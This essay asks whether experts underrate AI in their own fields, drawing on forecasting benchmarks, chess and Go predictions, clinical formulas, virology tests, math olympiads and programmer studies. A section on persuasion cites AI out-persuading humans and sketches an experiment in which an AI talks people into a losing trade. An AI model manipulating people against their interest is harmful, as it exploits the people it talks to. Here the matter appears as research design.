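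Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. He argues that sport is a misleading example because its organisers use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched and results unpredictable, since few people would watch a game with an obvious winner. The markets in the sports study beat the Brier score of someone who always says 50% by only 0.04. The professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website with mostly geopolitical questions, beat that baseline by 0.13.

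Goel and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They separately examined football games between a team that usually won and one that usually lost, and the markets' errors were still only slightly smaller, at 13.0 and 13.2 points compared with 13.5 for the simple model. Film revenues, too, are not designed to be unpredictable. But Goel (2010), a short summary also called *Prediction Without Markets*, accepted that markets might have a larger advantage elsewhere. *Corporate prediction markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2010) found a larger advantage at Google, Ford and a third company, where the markets' forecasts had a mean squared error up to 25% lower than the experts'. By the same measure, the markets' advantage over the simple models was about 6% for football and 11% for films.

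These studies compare existing methods with each other, so they can't show how close any of them is to the limit. The market's and the simple model's predictions of a film's revenue are both off by a factor of about two. That error could be irreducible, or it could be reduced with information about films that neither the traders nor the model had.

Alexander estimates how far AI might get on a scale where GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters score about 35, and someone who was always certain and always right would score 100. If AI beats the best humans by as much as markets beat simple models in Reeves's study, it will reach 56. If it beats them by as much as Samotsvety, a team of exceptional forecasters, claims to beat ordinary superforecasters, it will reach 65. Both figures assume that AI will make another advance of the same size, but Reeves argues that there may not be enough room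 left for one.

A better way to test whether a market's forecasts can be improved is to combine them with another forecaster's. If the price already reflected everything anyone could find out, adding a second forecast couldn't improve it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the news, reconciles several language-model forecasts and corrects their typical biases. On questions from busy prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the market, but the two combined were more accurate than the market alone. This suggests that those markets had not reached the limit, though it doesn't show how much further they could improve.

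According to Askwho Casts AI, which publishes audio versions of blog posts, Alexander argues that small gains on prediction markets, perhaps four to twelve percentage points, could have enormous practical value.

### How AI has done against the best human forecasters

Metaculus has compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems in four quarterly contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results. A score below zero means the AI team did worse.

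| Quarter | AI team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The AI team didn't narrow the gap that year and may have fallen further behind, though the intervals overlap. But individual models were improving quickly. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the combined forecast of its users by April 2026 and its professionals by mid-2027. In May, AI was still approaching the users' combined forecast. However, the projections cover language models given a single standard prompt. Developers also build systems that have a model research a question in several steps and average its forecasts, and *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good system of this kind improves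 forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate test called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions, half from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that superforecasters led AI by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. The institute expected AI to catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

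In July 2026, four months before that central estimate, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. A test comparing the accuracy of the best system, from a company called Cassi AI, with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally good, there would be a 41% chance of a difference at least as large in the same direction. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. All of these are well above the usual threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance, but a test can miss a real difference when there are too few questions.

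*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer who published the code, reports that only 57 of the market questions the superforecasters answered in 2024 had an outcome by August 2026. On these questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.017 better than the market's, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035. Cassi's system was 0.022 better than the market on the questions it had answered, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.040. These intervals are so wide that either the superforecasters or Cassi's system could be about 0.02 ahead of the other.

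AI and humans might also have similar scores because they started with the same information. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and the superforecasters saw such prices too. Dominus calculated that submitting this price unchanged would score 70.9 on the institute's scale, where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Three quarters of leaderboard entries scored no better than that. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, both lower than the price alone would score.

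Dominus also tested whether any of 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, had beaten the market. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were worse than the market and none was demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both beat the market when considered on their own, which is reasonable because other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis. Their scores therefore show some skill beyond copying the market price, but on half of the test their forecasts are fairly small adjustments to that price.

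Good Judgment has made a similar complaint about copying. It points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given. It also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted US interest rate decisions about as well as the market, partly because it relied on the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while market prices implied a probability of a little over 90%, and rates were cut. This was only one easy question, and Good Judgment, which reported the result, sells the superforecasters' forecasts.

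On September 5th, 2026, a bot won the summer Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, and other bots came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a few thousand dollars on it. His bot beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In the spring contest, the best bot had come third.

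The cup has hundreds of entrants but only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on who wins. Halfway through the summer, only two of the spring's top ten humans were in the top ten again, and the bot that came third in the spring was about 40th. Hindustan Times also notes that the humans who enter are not necessarily the best in the world. Still, it is hard to explain by luck alone why bots took three of the top five places. This result is good evidence that the best bots can compete with strong human forecasters over a few months, but weaker evidence that they are better.

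In a later post, Astral Codex Ten says that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions such as who will win an election. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did much worse when asked how one event would change the chances of another, such as how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions. To study whether AI can predict the effects of a decision, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with an election.

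### Reaching the human level or passing through it

AI may be level with superforecasters because both are near the limit, or because AI has only just reached them and is still improving. Both explanations fit the results so far, but they predict different results over the next few years.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI's Brier score was improving by about 0.016 a year. If AI reaches the superforecasters' score of 0.081 and keeps improving at that rate, its score will be about 0.065 a year later and 0.049 after two years. If the limit is at the human level, its score will stay near 0.08 even as the same models keep improving at other tasks. Researchers would need about 450 questions answered by both AI and superforecasters to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 0.016, assuming scores vary from question to question as much as in the earlier invented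 test.

Testing a predicted limit also requires a scale that stays the same. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although they hadn't made any new forecasts. The scale depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions so far, and the questions had become harder. Someone comparing an AI's scores from April and August could therefore mistake the change in scale for a halt in the AI's progress.

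If AI's scores do level off, researchers can test whether it has reached a limit by combining its forecasts with forecasts from other sources. If the combined forecasts are more accurate, the AI was missing something it could have known. If superforecasters, markets and rival AI systems all fail to improve its forecasts, it is more likely to be near a limit, though they might all be missing the same thing. Another test is to give the AI better access to information. In the newsletter Telling the Future (2026), a forecaster says that AI systems still can't read some web pages that humans can. He takes this as a sign that they have room to improve, because the problem should be fairly easy to fix.

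How far ahead AI can forecast may be an even clearer measure. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well at 300 days as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. The ordinary forecasters were therefore far from the limit of how far ahead events can be forecast. If AI could forecast as well at 600 days as superforecasters can at 300, then the superforecasters weren't near that limit either. The Metaculus Cup can't test this, because it lasts only four months.

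None of these contests quite matches Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about geopolitical events and particularly about teams of trained humans. Many of ForecastBench's questions cover other topics, such as share prices, and its superforecasters worked largely alone. Metaculus's four quarterly contests did use a team of professionals, which led in all of them, but the last contest ended in June 2025, before most of the systems that now compete with superforecasters existed.

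Human forecasters have also improved by using AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. A fair test of the prediction would have current AI systems compete with a team that can discuss the questions, use tools and update its forecasts. If AI alone clearly won across several hundred new political questions, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026 to replace the old human forecasts. Good Judgment warns that this round will have the same flaw as the last one if the superforecasters again work alone and don't update their forecasts.

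### What forecasters expected of AI forecasters

In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts on AI and related subjects and 2033 for the public. If forecasters were biased in favour of their own field, we would expect them to give a later date than the other groups.

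The own-field gap also accounts for how late people's forecasts are in general. Superforecasters were less likely than experts in AI forecasting to expect a sudden acceleration of AI, so if anything they tend to expect slower progress. Given that tendency, their early date for their own field is even further from what self-serving bias would produce. The July results suggest that all three groups' dates may have been too late, and that the superforecasters' date will prove the least wrong.

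But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the early date doesn't show much confidence in AI. Many superforecasters thought that AI would win because of how the test works. The test includes many questions about data, and the institute tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one of them might eventually beat the human score by chance. The superforecasters may have been right about how easy the test was to beat while thinking that AI would take much longer to match their real work. The survey would need questions about that work to show whether they thought so.

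Their objections might also be a way to protect their status. A forecaster who expects AI to win can make this less painful by deciding in advance that winning won't mean much. But the objections are sound. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its human data are old, and Dominus's analysis supports the worry about market questions. We would expect experts to notice such problems first, so we can't tell from the survey whether status influenced them.

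In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters also gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Metaculus Cup, which was already under way, and a 95% chance of winning a Cup before 2030. A bot won the summer contest that September. This is another case in which forecasters did not expect AI to succeed so soon, though the 15% forecast may still have been sound, since events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven.

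Nate Silver estimated that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen estimated one or two. Silver's estimate now looks much too long and Cowen's looks about right, at least for questions like those on ForecastBench.

Telling the Future argued in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but within a year its writer thought they were close. He had doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but then they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. He also came to think that judgement matters less in forecasting than he had believed. He argues that people use judgement partly because a full analysis would take too long, while AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. An AI system read Ethiopian election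 results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another to learn about the Pope's travel plans.

His earlier view fits the idea that people define excellence by their own strengths, since he gave a large role to a skill that experienced human forecasters have and AI seemed to lack. But it was also a reasonable reading of the evidence, and he says it was probably correct at the time. If he was biased this way, it didn't stop him from changing his mind when AI improved.

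He has also been working with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, so he now has an interest in people believing that AI forecasts are good. We can't tell how much this affected his view. He does admit that tournament results are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons, which doesn't help the company and is some reason to trust him.

Another superforecaster, Tom Liptay, works for FutureSearch, which also sells AI forecasts. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the company's co-founder Dan Schwarz says Liptay knows that AI will surpass him and that his job isn't secure in the medium term. That forecast would go against Liptay's interest as an employee, but it comes from his employer, who has a commercial interest in repeating it.

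### Persuading people to act against their interest

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. Reeves accepts persuasion as a meaningful test of their view, though he rejects forecasting as one. When he wrote about it in July 2026, he had answers from two leading AI models that AI was already superhuman at persuasion, but he didn't believe them.

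Some evidence already supported them. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had been more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Both groups are much better at persuasion than most people, so these results are strong evidence that AI's general ability to persuade is not limited to the human level.

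People can change their minds about a debating topic without giving anything up. Donating costs money, so it is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but many people give to charity without being pressed and are glad they did. Persuading someone to hand over their savings to a fraudster is harder, because the victim has a strong reason to be suspicious and a friend or a bank may warn them. Narayanan and Kapoor included the condition about self-interest in their original prediction, so they didn't add it later to explain away a bad result.

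A study of donations could come closer to testing the prediction by asking donors later whether they stand by their decision. Suppose an AI persuades 30 out of 100 people to donate, and canvassers persuade 10 out of 100. A week later, everyone receives accurate information about the charity and about how the persuader tried to influence them. If 29 of the AI's donors and 9 of the canvassers' donors would give again, each persuaded only one person to do something they regret. The AI would be three times as good at raising money but no better at getting people to act against their interest. If only 15 of the AI's donors would give again, and the canvassers' result stayed the same, the AI would be much better at both.

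Researchers can't ethically try to talk people out of their savings, but they could give participants £50 and have an AI or an experienced salesperson try to persuade them to exchange it for a voucher worth £20. Participants would know both values, so it would be hard to argue that the exchange was good for them. The researchers could repeat the test with increasingly capable models. If the share of people who accept the voucher levelled off near the salespeople's rate, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, at least for small sums and a single conversation. If it kept rising well past that rate, that would count against their prediction, even if most participants still refused.

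## Experts' predictions about AI in their own fields, and what happened

Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion may take years to settle. But we can already check predictions that chess players, clinicians, virologists and mathematicians made about AI in their own fields. Many of these experts underrated AI, which suggests bias only where outsiders at the time underrated it less.

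### Forty years of chess predictions

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. According to AGIRecord, an online catalogue of failed AI predictions, the best programs of 1968 were still well below master level. *Computers and Chess* recounts that other early programmers predicted in 1959 that a computer would be champion before 1970. They had little evidence to go on, since the first person to lose to a chess program, in 1958, was a secretary who had learned the game an hour earlier.

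Strong chess players were more cautious. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master (the rank below grandmaster), bet that no program would beat him within ten years. Several AI researchers, including John McCarthy, bet against him. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy saw no point in playing a formal match until 1977, because no program was good enough. He won the bet in 1978 by beating CHESS 4.7. Levy had correctly predicted that programs would not surpass his own level in that time, while the AI researchers, who were outsiders to professional chess, had overrated them.

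Ten years later the programs were much better. *'Deep Thought' in chess*, a newspaper column from early 1989, reports that Deep Thought had become the first program to beat a leading grandmaster, Bent Larsen, under tournament conditions. That autumn the world champion, Garry Kasparov, won both games of a short match against it. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Deep Thought's builders hadn't expected it to win.

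Also in 1989, 43 computer scientists and strong players at the World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton predicted when, if ever, a program would beat the world champion. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an internet newsgroup discussion, gives some of the answers. The average, excluding "never", was 2005, and the median was about 2000. IBM's Deep Blue, the successor to Deep Thought, beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, about three years before the median prediction.

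The table adds some other forecasts from the period. A positive error means that the forecaster underrated AI.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, AI researchers | 1958 | by 1968 | −29 |
| Hans Berliner, former world correspondence champion and programmer | 1989 | by 1992 | −5 |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, builder of Deep Thought | 1989 | 1994 | −3 |
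| Larry Kaufman, International Master | 1989 | 1995 | −2 |
| Robert Hyatt, programmer | 1989 | 2000 | +3 |
| David Levy, International Master | 1989 | 2014 | +17 |
| Jim Adams, Association for Computing Machinery | 1990 | by 1994 | −3 |
| Robert Hyatt again | 1993 | 2010 to 2020 | +13 to +23 |

Adams's forecast comes from Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990). Playing strength doesn't explain the differences. Kaufman and Levy held the same title, but their forecasts were 19 years apart. Berliner had been a world champion at correspondence chess, yet he expected machines to overtake Kasparov almost immediately. Berliner and Hsu both built chess programs, and people who build machines have their own reasons to expect a lot from them.

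Levy's answer is odd because he had already made a better forecast. In 1986 he plotted programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line, which reached world champion level in 1994, three years too early. Yet in 1989 he answered 2014, and Deep Thought beat him 4–0 that December. He had won his first bet because he was right to doubt the optimists, and that may have made him too slow to trust his own graph.

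Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, said he changed his mind after spending a couple of years on the isolated passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop but no friendly pawn can protect. Sometimes it wins the game, and sometimes the opponent surrounds and captures it. Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but his program couldn't look far enough ahead. In a tournament two weeks earlier, it had created such a pawn and barely drawn the game. He concluded that programs needed much better chess knowledge to beat players like Kasparov and postponed his forecast by 10 to 20 years, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov four years later.

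Hyatt's inside knowledge made his forecast worse. He knew exactly what his program couldn't do, and seems to have assumed that other programmers would need as long as he would to overcome those limits. He also doubted that Deep Blue would search 14 half-moves ahead.

Predictions from five other people in the newsgroup give a rough comparison. They named years from 1994 to 2020 for a machine to win a match or play at the champion's level. The median, 2003, was six years too late, while the midpoint of Hyatt's range was 18 years too late. But these five were volunteers who followed computer chess, not a sample of the public. A sixth reader said a machine would never win a match because no champion would agree to play one, which isn't a forecast of machines' ability.

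Kasparov made the most famous wrong prediction. In a 1989 interview, which *Chess and Computers* reproduces, he said that no machine would ever beat him because programs lack intuition and imagination. He asked whether anyone could picture a machine writing a novel or conducting the interview. Bob Meadley, an Australian reader, correctly replied that a program could win without originality, since plenty of champions had played dull, sound chess and a program could do the same.

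Kasparov's view fits the theory that people define excellence by their own strengths, since his strength was imaginative attack. But he also played at the highest human level, so we can't tell whether he had his own ability or human ability in mind. We don't know how unusual his view was among players, because Meadley gave no date and two of the 43 people in Edmonton are too few to represent the chess world.

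Even the outcome is open to argument. In a mailing-list message, Crocker (1997) wrote that nobody could yet claim Simon and Newell's prediction had succeeded. He said that IBM had tuned Deep Blue to beat Kasparov and that it would probably not have got through the preliminary rounds that human challengers have to win. Using that standard would slightly improve the record of the 1989 pessimists relative to the optimists.

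### Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, studied the games and thought the program was clearly below his level. He predicted that he would beat it 5–0 or 4–1 when they met in March 2016, but AlphaGo won 4–1.

Lee may have judged the October games correctly, but he wrongly expected a similar opponent in March, after DeepMind had spent five more months improving the program. A beginner could have made the same mistake of expecting future AI to resemble current AI.

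After AlphaGo's first game against Lee, Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, wrote that the program might beat Lee but couldn't beat Ke himself. Pride may well have shaped that prediction, but he changed his mind within days. After studying the first three games, he said he would probably lose too, though he regained some confidence when Lee won the fourth. He lost all three of his own games against AlphaGo the following year.

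The programmers had also been too pessimistic. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, then one of the best Go programs, told *Wired* magazine that beating a top player without a handicap might take another ten years, but it took only two. Coulom had no title to defend and, if anything, had reason to hope that programs would win soon. The champions' overconfidence is therefore weak evidence that being champions biased their forecasts.

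### Clinicians and simple formulas

Psychologists were arguing about whether machines could replace expert judgement before anyone used the term "artificial intelligence". In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. A clinician can read the file and form a judgement, or a clerk can put a few facts into a fixed formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in all but one the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

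In 1996 William Grove and Paul Meehl reported on 136 studies that compared human predictions with a formula's. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the human was better in 8. In most of those 8, the human had information that the formula lacked. A meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues in 2000 found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and one by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006 found a difference of 13%.

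Many clinicians kept relying on their own judgement. Grove and Meehl thought some feared for their jobs or their self-image, some disliked the idea of a computer competing with a human mind, and some had never learned enough statistics to follow the argument.

Meehl himself had described the clinicians' best reply. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema every Friday. If he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows this will make a better prediction than the formula. Clinicians do see such facts, but if they override the formula ten times and only three of the exceptions are real, they replace seven good predictions with bad ones. The studies suggest that something like this often happens.

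This is the best evidence in any field that experts overrate their own judgement compared with a mechanical rule, because it covers so many studies over such a long time. It is weaker evidence about forecasts, since the clinicians mostly objected to existing formulas and didn't say how good future ones would be. Nobody asked engineers or shopkeepers whether they would trust a formula over a psychologist, so we can't tell whether clinicians were more reluctant because their own profession was at stake. Meehl, one of the first people to recognise the problem, was himself a practising psychotherapist.

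### Virologists and a test of laboratory skill

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, which virologists normally learn through years in the laboratory. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts on the same questions.

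Before anyone knew o3's score, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most participants said after 2030, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. By April 2025, within months of the survey, o3 had matched that team.

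Most of the experts placed an imminent development at least five years too late. It may even have already happened when they made their predictions, since SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that models had begun to surpass experts about a year before the results came out. SecureBio, which helped create the test, hadn't expected this either.

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI, and most of the error was common to both groups. About three quarters of the 46 experts had experience of laboratory biology, so some of their error could come from underrating AI at their own work. They may have given somewhat later dates than the superforecasters, who had no stake in that work. Both groups may have reasoned that a test on which experts score 22% must be very hard for AI as well.

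Soon afterwards, virologists erred in the opposite direction. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. All the novices could use the internet, and Active Site randomly chose which of them could also use language models from summer 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with forecasts from 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters. The figures are the percentage of novices who completed all three tasks.

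| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts were between those of the other two groups. About five novices succeeded without AI and about four with it, so chance could easily explain the difference.

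The virologists' forecast for novices with AI was 35 points too high, and the superforecasters' was 11 points too high. Most of the virologists' error, about 23 points, came from overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They overestimated what AI would add by about 11 points, compared with 9 for the superforecasters. After years of practice, the virologists may have forgotten how hard it is to keep cells alive for the first time.

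That fits the idea that forecasters judge a task by the effort it takes them, but the evidence is weak because there were only 17 virologists. The difference between their forecasts and everyone else's had a p-value of 0.065 for novices with AI and 0.179 for novices without AI.

The two studies also show why a forecast needs to specify the task. AI did better than most virologists at answering questions about experiments, but it did not measurably help novices carry them out. A forecast that AI "will reach the level of a virologist" could therefore count as right by the first result and wrong by the second.

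### Mathematicians and the Olympiad

In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Willison reports that OpenAI's model scored 35 of 42 points. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, OpenAI tested it under the students' rules, with two four-and-a-half-hour sessions and no tools or internet.

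In February 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had won a silver medal at the International Math Olympiad as a student, gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the contest's hardest problem by 2025 and perhaps 8% for a gold. His forecast is quoted in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no such medal, said at least 16%. Both thought it unlikely, and two forecasts are too few to tell whether Christiano's own experience of the contest lowered his estimate.

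Later that year, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast the same event and three other measures of AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
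|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The AI experts and the superforecasters both underrated AI on all four questions, and the superforecasters underrated it more. The superforecasters may have been relying on a habit of expecting little to change, which usually works well for them. They also expected slower progress on other AI questions. According to Hadshar, their median date for an advanced AI that passes several demanding tests was 2060, compared with 2046 for the AI experts, though only nine AI experts answered that question.

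Expertise alone did not make the forecasts more accurate. In both AI and climate technology, specialists expected more progress in their own field than superforecasters did. This optimism happened to help their accuracy on AI but hurt it on climate technology. The climate specialists expected equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

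The tournament's experts on these questions worked on AI, so their forecasts don't show what mathematicians expected. The best-known forecast by a mathematician came in November 2024, when the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very difficult unpublished problems. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, looked at some of the hardest and thought AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. At the time, the best models could solve fewer than 2% of the problems. By January 2026, an OpenAI model had solved nearly a third of a harder set that Epoch AI had since added.

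Tao was too pessimistic, but so were the AI researchers who made forecasts about the Putnam competition. Nobody seems to have asked a comparable group of non-mathematicians about FrontierMath when it launched, so we can't tell whether being a mathematician led Tao to predict a later date.

### Programmers who expected too much

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI can do, ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%.

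METR also asked economists, who predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and machine-learning researchers, who predicted 38%. The programmers expected less from AI in their own work than these outsiders did, as the theory of self-serving bias predicts, but they were also more accurate. Their forecast was wrong by 43 percentage points, compared with nearly 60 for the outsiders. The programmers knew, for example, how much of a large project's context exists only in its maintainers' heads.

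Knowing the work didn't help the programmers much in judging their own speed. Even after finishing the tasks, they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In February 2026 METR reported on a newer round, in which programmers from the first study appeared to be about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error still included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers now refused to do certain tasks without AI. Given these results, the programmers' original forecast of a speedup looks about a year early.

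### Radiologists, translators and the difference between skill and jobs

In 2016, Hinton predicted that deep learning would soon surpass radiologists in skill, and said that nobody needed to train for the job any more.

The first prediction was partly right. In 2020, for example, researchers at Google reported that a program had read mammograms more accurately than six radiologists. But radiologists also read many other kinds of scans, advise doctors and talk to patients. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

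The second claim was wrong. AI as Normal Technology reports that radiology employment has grown since then, even though radiologists use AI eagerly. One reason is that people buy more of a service when it becomes faster and cheaper. If AI halved the time radiologists need per scan, and hospitals then ordered two and a half times as many scans, radiologists would have 25% more work than before.

Hinton was an expert on AI, not radiology, so his mistake can't show that people underrate AI in their own field. Radiologists who told him they would still have jobs in 2021 were right, but perhaps for the wrong reason, such as believing that no program would ever match them at reading scans.

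AI as Normal Technology says that machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, but that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. A translator who predicted in 2016 that no machine would ever translate as well as she did, and that she would still be working in ten years, could have been wrong about the machines but right about her job. Whether she counts as a good forecaster of AI would then depend on whether we looked at employment or at translation tests.

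In the same keynote, Narayanan estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work even before AI. If AI did that third instantly, the other two thirds would remain, so each engineer could finish at most one and a half times as much. A programmer who says that AI won't replace her may therefore still think it writes better code than she does.

### Why famous failures are poor evidence

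People remember Kasparov's "never" because he was the world champion and lost, but hardly anyone remembers Kaufman's forecast, which was two years too early. A list of expert forecasts drawn from the ones people still tell stories about will therefore contain far too many like Kasparov's.

Selective retelling can greatly distort the record. Suppose experts made 200 forecasts about their own fields, 100 too late and 100 too early. If writers retell 20 of the late ones and only two of the early ones, 91% of the forecasts a reader sees will have underrated AI, even though the full set showed no such tendency.

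Writers who think people exaggerate AI select the opposite kind of example. Ray Kurzweil forecast in 1990 that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. The website AGIRecord acknowledges this but still lists the forecast as incorrect, because other predictions he made around the same time, such as speech replacing keyboards, didn't come true on schedule. By that standard, almost anyone who makes several predictions would be listed as wrong.

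Forecasts collected from a whole group before the outcome avoid most of this problem, because they include people whose answers nobody would have remembered. Five of the cases here are of this kind: the Edmonton poll, the 2022 tournament, the virology test, the laboratory trial and METR's experiment. The Edmonton answers aren't divided into players and programmers, so the two groups can't be compared. In the other four, insiders and outsiders answered the same question. Only METR's programmers clearly expected less from AI than outsiders did, and they were more accurate than the outsiders. Four studies are far too few to rule out a bias in other fields, and none of them surveyed mathematicians or grandmasters as a group. But the cases that look most like vanity are mostly single remarks by famous people, with nothing to compare them to.

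| Case | Insiders' error | What outsiders expected |
|---|---|---|
| Levy's bet, 1968 | None | AI researchers overrated AI |
| Edmonton chess poll, 1989 | Median slightly underrated AI | No separate group |
| Kasparov on chess, 1989 | Underrated AI | No dated forecast to compare |
| Hyatt on chess, 1993 | Underrated AI | Newsgroup readers underrated it less |
| Lee Sedol and Ke Jie on Go, 2016 | Underrated AI | A Go programmer had also underrated it |
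| Clinicians on formulas, from 1954 | Underrated formulas | Unknown |
| AI experts on the Olympiad, 2022 | Underrated AI | Superforecasters underrated it more |
| Tao on FrontierMath, 2024 | Underrated AI | Unknown |
| Experts on the virology test, 2025 | Underrated AI | Superforecasters made a similar error |
| Virologists on AI's help to novices, 2025 | Overrated AI, and novices even more | Superforecasters overrated AI slightly less |
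| Programmers on their own speed, 2025 | Overrated AI | Economists and AI researchers overrated it more |
| Radiology, 2016 | No group forecast to check | Hinton overrated AI's effect on jobs |

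## What a proven bias would show about the forecast

Suppose an experiment showed that a grandmaster expects chess programs to stop improving near the level of the best humans because that is close to her own level. We might conclude that her forecast is false, that it is no evidence about the limit, or that it is weaker evidence than we thought. Evidence of bias alone rarely shows that a forecast is false, though critics often argue as if it did.

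### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

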